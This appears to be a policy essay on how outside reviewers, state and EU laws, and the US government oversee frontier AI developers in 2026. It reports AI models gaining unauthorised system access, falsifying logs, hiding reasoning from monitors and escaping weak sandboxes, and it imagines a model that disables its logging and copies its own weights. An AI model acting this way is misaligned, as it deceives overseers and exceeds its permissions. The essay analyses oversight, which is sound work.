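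A company can't show reviewers a problem that it hasn't found. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

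The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not yet know about it in March, when METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR could have found the incident only by searching the raw records itself, and doing so better than Anthropic had.

The same episode is also a good argument for outside reviews, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for one. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the company found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

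#### Models that recognise a test

In its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about tests that a model can recognise. Rost pointed out that full access does not solve this problem. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believed.

In May, AISI described more than twenty ways existing oversight methods could stop working. Some were already visible, including models' growing ability to recognise tests. AISI thought existing methods still mostly worked well on the systems of the time.

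#### Reasoning that nobody can read

Reviewers have relied a good deal on the reasoning that models write down. METR had the companies' raw chains of thought for its May report, and it could see Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning during the ten business days of access it had to assess the model before release (METR, 2026). Reviewers with the same access would learn less about a model that reasons without writing anything down.

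AISI defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In its tests, newer models could solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning. They were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. When researchers told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

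The researchers had instructed the models to hide things or escape, so these results show what the models can do, not how often they do it in normal work. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a company could keep its promise to show reviewers all of a model's reasoning while the reviewers learned less from it with each new model.

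### Levels of assurance and the independence of reviewers

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much work supports a conclusion. For *reasonable assurance*, an auditor collects enough evidence to state positively that, for example, a company's accounts are fair. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. METR's misalignment review is closer to limited assurance because it was based on a single document written by the company, although METR found plenty to criticise.

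*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposed a four-level scale made for AI. The lowest level is an audit of one system over a limited period, and the highest consists of continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

Either scale would show how hard a reviewer had looked, but an auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. Financial auditors have one, including detailed rules on how to report revenue. Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than certify the claims companies already make. If she is right, a formal audit could give a false impression of precision.

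METR's own reviews show how much the terms can vary:

| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers had | What a company could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-company report, May | Best internal models with raw reasoning; private information on use and monitoring | Remove its own private information or leave silently, but not block the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit the summary, which METR then had to sign off |
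| Misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Automated research section, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

METR had more control over what it published in the May report than in the September summary or the October review, which it had agreed to before Anthropic offered evaluators wider access.

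#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over their published analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

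Embedded evaluators can follow up on something odd when they see it, so they should be better than visiting reviewers at detecting hidden action. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

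METR uses the companies' models free of charge for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free access is arguably a form of operational dependence, since a reviewer that loses it may be unable to do much of its work.

The charge that METR is too friendly to Anthropic looks weaker after the October review, because an overly friendly reviewer would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". Gyges also wrote before the new access began. His point about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but cannot stop anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers. Such powers would not be enough on their own, as FINMA's failure to use its strongest ones at Credit Suisse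 shows, but they would at least prevent a company from dismissing a supervisor it disliked.

A government tester solves part of the problem because the companies don't fund it. But METR and AISI are partners, so their conclusions may be less independent of each other than those of unconnected bodies.

### Believing a reviewer without seeing the evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how an agent got past the company's monitors might help someone else do the same. The race models also give some reason not to help a competitor catch up.

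These reasons justify withholding details more than withholding conclusions. Anthropic withheld the examples that worsened METR's opinion of its monitoring, but it let METR publish the opinion. Readers therefore know that the withheld evidence was unfavorable, but not how strong it was.

Cotra wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that a reviewer wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the reviewer's judgement on hard scientific questions. Outside scientists could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She adds that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so publication is the main way they learn from each other's safety work. Redacting that work to slow competitors down could also slow the spread of better precautions.

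When evidence has to stay private, a reviewer can publish the terms of the review and say which conclusions depend on hidden material, as METR now does. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than the company, could examine the same material and publish a separate opinion. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of each redacted passage, as Anthropic did with its reports of software flaws, and release the passage once it is no longer sensitive. People could then check whether the redaction was justified, and expecting that check would give the company less reason to hide something merely because it was embarrassing.

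None of this would show how often reviewers miss a real danger. Planting faults for reviewers to find, as has been proposed for testing companies' own monitoring, could measure this. That would help readers judge whether a reassuring review should lower their estimate of the risk a little, as in the first case above, or a lot.

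## Laws that make developers tell governments and the public

METR and AISI saw what developers agreed to show them, and a developer could end the arrangement. A law can make disclosure mandatory. California has required the largest developers to report to the state since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The EU has had similar duties in law since August 2025. Most of these laws give officials information but let the company decide whether to halt a model.

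### The duties in California, New York and the EU

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares most of its definitions with California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed a first version of RAISE in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

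According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describes how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act.

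| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
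| What | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | A safety framework; a report on each model before it goes on the market; serious incidents |
| How soon after an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
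| Internal models | Yes, with a risk summary every three months or on a schedule the company sets | Yes, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Throughout a model's life, if the company places it on the EU market |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework; a report with each release; yearly anonymous totals of incidents | The same, with totals from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, in some cases |
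| What a company may redact | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Commercially sensitive details and any that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Authority to stop a model | None | None on grounds of danger | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market |

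BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the European incident deadlines. The fines come from Article 101 of the Act and the power to withdraw a model from Article 93. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office can enforce the rules on new models from August 2026 but has to wait until August 2027 for older ones.

For a developer earning $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine for a violation would be $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be about $1.5 billion.

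SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. If the framework says that the company will not use a model internally until certain safeguards are in place, using it earlier violates the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore only partly addresses Rost's concern about developers overseeing themselves.

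New York comes slightly closer to licensing. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying its share of the office's costs. But the office can't refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Both state laws also have a gap where secrecy could matter most. Any frontier developer must report a critical incident, but the penalty clauses apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that raised billions from investors, kept its only model in-house and sold nothing would not have to give the states summaries of internal risk, and the penalty clauses would not apply if it hid an incident.

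### One incident under the three laws

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to help build the next one. The model switches off the program that records its actions, writes false entries in the log and copies its own weights to a rented server. Nobody is hurt, and the company's engineers work out what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

Whether either state is told about it depends on how its law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The one remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

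If the company decides that the deception meets this standard, the deadlines are:

- *Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.*: New York's office, if anyone was developing or running the model in New York.
- *Saturday 6 March*: the EU's AI Office, if the company treats the copying as a serious cybersecurity breach and the rules cover the model.
- *Tuesday 16 March*: California's Office of Emergency Services.

It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover a model that is never sold. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including before customers have it. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market, so a company could argue that the rules don't cover a model it never intends to sell. A company with no New York office and no plans to sell the model in Europe might have to report an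 incident only to California, 15 days later.

The public would hear about the incident much later, if at all. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The incident would appear in anonymous totals in January 2028, ten months after it happened. California's officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government before then. But none of the three laws would let anyone order the company to stop using the model internally.

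The company might instead conclude that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It would then not have to report the incident to either state, and officials who did not know about it could not challenge that conclusion.

The OpenAI agents' falsified logs and break-ins in the summer of 2026 raise similar questions. The incidents apparently injured nobody, and lawyers could disagree about whether a cybersecurity test designed to provoke hacking was also "designed to elicit" deception of the company that ran it.

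The two deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when a developer *discovers* an incident, and OpenAI could have dated its discovery to its July audit. New York's 72 hours can start when a developer learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If RAISE had been in force, an investigator could have asked whether OpenAI already had such facts in May, when its engineers first noticed the traffic.

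### Audits and employees

These deadlines don't help if a company misjudges an incident or hides it, so Illinois added an outside check. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor gains information about the developer but no authority to stop anything it does. The audits start in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum fines are the same as New York's.

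Employees can reveal what a company has not reported. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain staff for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

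This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer who happens to find a falsified log may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, so the employees who described their fears to Axios could not have relied on it.

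Illinois protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislators omitted whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

### Investors and consumers

Companies must also disclose information under laws that are not about AI. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks, and investors can sue over a false statement in the filing. Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 disclosed its voting arrangements and also its use of AI to write code. Infobae reported that month that, according to the statement, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over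 45 times the 2024 level. These figures are some evidence of how far AI is already building AI, and they became public because Anthropic wanted to raise money.

Securities law informs the public but gives it no say over a model. It is also a poor way to learn about dangers to people other than investors, because the test for disclosure is whether a fact matters to investors. A company might have to disclose a flaw that could lose it a large customer, but might mention a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people only in a general warning. Developers that stay private don't have to make these filings.

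The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can demand information from developers itself. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could change how it designs its models.

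With a subpoena, the agency chooses what to ask, so the company's own definition of a serious incident matters less than it does under a reporting duty. But officials need some idea of what to ask for. The FTC usually looks at whether a company treated its customers unfairly or deceived them, so it would have difficulty investigating a model with no customers unless the company had made misleading public claims about it.

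The FTC does have some authority to intervene. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete facial-recognition algorithms built from its users' pictures. But that remedy came after the harm, and the FTC has no general power to halt a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give a federal official that power. It grew out of a discussion draft of June 2026. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026), although several Democrats supported it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on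 containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of September, the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the thresholds, which look back over 36 months:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
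| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each release; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to keep assessing whether the safeguards are good enough |

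The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed organisation in the top tier would have the harder task of assessing whether the framework is any good. The benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and applying it partly means judging how much danger other people should bear.

These assessors would be much better placed than METR was in most of its 2026 reviews. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff, and they would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not veto it. The company would still choose and hire its assessor, but the government would license assessors and could revoke a licence for lack of independence. The bill also shields assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Without some protection,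 few organisations might take the work, but the shield also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be thorough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It includes theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The imagined company would have to report its incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, whatever it thought about the deception. Delay could lead to fines of up to $1 million a day.

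#### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The process would go as follows:

1. A report arrives, or an assessor decides that the risk is imminent and must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning the company first if there is no time. It takes effect when the company receives it.
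3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings.
5. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings.

If the company asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the decision takes the full 30, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. This time limit protects a company from an indefinite shutdown on weak evidence, but it gives officials little time to assess a model they may be seeing for the first time. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

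This is the only American measure described here that would give the government both prompt knowledge of an internal model and authority to stop its use. The public might not know that anyone had used the authority, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days.

The bill would also bar states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and bring cases.

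States would lose the ability to fix weaknesses in the federal rules. One weakness is that officials could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods later let someone train an equally dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring it within the law. A secretive company with large investments and almost no revenue would stay in the bottom tier, though it would still face fines for hiding an incident.

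### Calls for a power to slow development

Some AI company employees want more than emergency powers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter creates no duty to disclose or power to stop development, but it shows legislators that many people with access to the technology think such a power may become necessary.

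Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its parts would do different jobs:

- Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies would provide knowledge.
- A government power to block risky training would provide authority.
- A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor would provide time.

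Amodei opposes a general pause. Unlike an emergency order, the proposed waiting period would apply without anyone having to prove a danger first. It would delay the riskiest use until outsiders had examined it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government must gather evidence while the company keeps working. The waiting period would need the same inspections and careful definitions as Patel's rule.

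### Capture, cost and leaks

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because a leading company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a challenger can, and if every developer has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead. A power to block training could also end up blocking a rival's training.

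A company's support for a rule doesn't show whether its motives are sincere or self-serving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competitors can both gain from slowing down together when the danger is high enough, so either kind of company might ask for the same law. Looking at whom the rule would burden is more useful. The existing laws exempt small companies from most duties, and SB 53's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. A waiting period that applied only to models stronger than anything already public would let challengers catch up while the leader waited. A waiting period for every new model would deserve Sacks's criticism much more.

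The cost of complying with the current laws looks modest. Companies can meet California's and New York's publication duties with the model documentation they already produce, and both states can accept equivalent federal incident reports. Audits will cost more, and any differences between state laws will add to the cost as more laws are passed.

Keeping the reports secret is a harder problem. A government file of reports on the most capable unreleased models would interest foreign spies, and under the FRONTIER Act dozens of state attorneys general might hold copies. The laws limit access to officials who need the information, and California requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Such a brief report limits what a thief could learn, but it may not give officials enough information to act. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to send the Under Secretary unredacted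 copies of documents they had published with redactions, while SB 53 and RAISE only require companies to keep the unredacted information for five years.

### Whether anyone can use the reports

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law based on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. Supporters can answer that legislators need reports before they can write better laws, and that companies behave more carefully when others will read about their actions.

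That answer assumes that the agencies receiving the reports can evaluate them. California sends reports about AI systems deceiving their makers to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires the agency to review them but gives it neither AI specialists nor a budget to hire them. New York's design is better in this respect because developers pay for a dedicated office that can write rules requiring more information. Both offices will still compete for staff with the companies they oversee, which can pay far more.

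A reader without expertise could still notice, for example, that one developer has reported ten incidents and another none. To find out whether the second developer is safer or just reports less, the office receiving the reports would need to inspect that developer's records, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE expressly gives its reporting office that power.

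## What governments keep from the public and from each other

Laws like SB 53 give a state office some of what developers know. How much citizens then learn depends on the officials. In 2026, the American government learned a good deal about frontier models but published very little of it.

### Test results for Chinese models only

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models that companies submit voluntarily. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid worries that models such as Anthropic's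 Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, and in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader, that its staff answered to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research.

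The last of those claims is too sweeping. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists several publications since June, including evaluations of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, a joint test with Britain and draft guidance. None of the listed publications evaluates an American model. Few such evaluations appeared before June either, so the halt did not end a regular supply. But an American hospital can now read its government's assessment of a Chinese model but not of the American one it is more likely to buy.

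Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that CAISI's findings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Customers could use findings about flaws in American models in the same way.

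### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order behind the pause, number 14409, is public. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- a *classified benchmarking process* to measure models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models";
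- a *voluntary framework* under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The order also does not require anyone to report to Congress or the public on how the framework works.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy describes what happened next in a court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), as does the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Both accounts are critical of the administration.

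| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What it or the company told the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Issued an export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and shut both down worldwide | No list of the "trusted partners" who got Mythos 5 back first |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | OpenAI disclosed the request |
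| 14 July | Launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws | A short press release that named no participating companies |
| 3 August | Said the testing framework was finished | That it existed |

An unnamed White House official conceded that the Trump administration's AI framework was not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Two days later, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it. Axios had learned of one clause, which says nothing in the framework restricts open models after their developer releases them.

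*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers had read the government's unpublished review framework by early September, while most open-source developers had not. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to publish it.

In mid-October the legal site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* by Adam Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. Conner could describe what the executive order had asked for, but he could not establish which models the framework covers, who has a copy, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government.

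The framework seems to have stayed secret since then. Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September and reached an agreement with the government later that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents anyway.

Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI saw the government force a competitor's models offline, and two weeks later it accepted limits on its own launch. It then waited for official approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely in July. This is good evidence that companies felt pressure, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused. Outsiders can't check while the terms are secret.

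### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the meeting began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Counting from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

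Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He and its three other leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

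Participants at the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites, so the demand for reports came with no deadline, fine or new legal definition of an incident. This has some advantages, since an official can ask about visa applications, which would hardly count as a critical safety incident in California, and a company that remembers the 90 minutes in June has good reason to answer. But a company can't be sure what it must report, and outsiders can't judge whether it has complied. California must at least publish anonymous yearly totals of the incidents reported to it, while the Force works under a charter rather than a disclosure law.

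The companies would also report their failures to a system built by a defence official. The Defense Department is one of their customers and had spent most of the year in a dispute with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The White House rejected any limits and banned the military from using Claude, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems.

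OpenAI quickly took over the work. Sam Altman said he had received guarantees against the same two uses. According to the essay *All Lawful Use*, observers doubted this because the department had just refused Anthropic the same guarantees. Only parts of OpenAI's agreement have leaked, so outsiders can't properly compare the two sets of terms.

The government's case rests on the influence a developer keeps over its model. Anthropic trains each version of Claude and decides what the model will refuse to do. A military customer can't reliably find a hidden restriction by inspecting a trained model, so it would have to trust the company not to add one. If the model refused a lawful order during an operation, soldiers might die because a private firm had disagreed with an elected government.

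Anthropic feared that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would in practice count as "lawful" uses. The law may not have caught up with what AI makes possible. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy commercial records about millions of people, it could use a model to build a profile of each person without breaking any rule written for human analysts.

The military can't see what Anthropic does to Claude, Anthropic can't see what the military does with it on classified networks, and the public can't see what either of them does. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to check a promise not to use Claude for surveillance unless it kept some technical control or some view of how the military used the model. The government calls that continuing influence a security risk.

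Two courts have reached different results on two designations of Anthropic made under different laws, according to a November 2026 account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

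The rulings don't flatly contradict each other, because a government can punish a supplier for its opinions even if that supplier also poses a risk. But the majority's reasoning also applies to every other company that trains and updates the models it supplies, including OpenAI, because they all have this kind of influence. The government could answer that only Anthropic had shown a wish to use it.

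Developers also need such influence for safety, for instance to correct dangerous behaviour that appears after delivery. If armed forces respond to the ruling by demanding models that the developer can't monitor or change, the people who know most about a model's faults will learn of new ones only after others do.

### What official secrecy protects

The White House has argued that parts of its evaluation process need to be confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. There are at least three good reasons for some secrecy. A clearinghouse like GOLD EAGLE holds a list of unrepaired software flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker. A hacking benchmark designed with the NSA's help may reveal what the NSA can do. A developer that had seen the benchmark's questions could also train its model to do well, or badly, on them. A government that wants to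 negotiate limits with China may not want to reveal how capable it thinks Chinese models are.

These reasons apply to flaws, test questions and intelligence assessments, but much less to the rules of the process. Protect Democracy is asking for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It is not asking for the classified benchmarks. Officials might reasonably withhold some of the names, since thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to find an unreleased model, but publishing the criteria would not carry that risk.

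Thompson's test is that the decision to keep a secret should itself be public. The classification of the benchmarks meets this test because the president announced it, so citizens can argue about whether they should be classified. But nobody has publicly given a comparable justification for withholding the whole framework, which the government admits is unclassified, so that part of the order fails the test.

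#### What goes unchecked

The June directive shows how hard it is for outsiders to catch an official mistake. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that a test by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. The researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic's tests then showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

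That sequence suggests an error but doesn't prove one. Many of those executives' companies may have wanted the models back, and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. If so, an independent person with access to it could have confirmed that it existed. Without such a person, the public has a company's tests but no explanation from the government.

Favouritism would be just as hard to detect. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He also thinks officials could secretly require a model to give politically slanted answers as a condition of its release. There is no evidence that any of this has happened, though the present arrangements would produce little evidence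 if it had.

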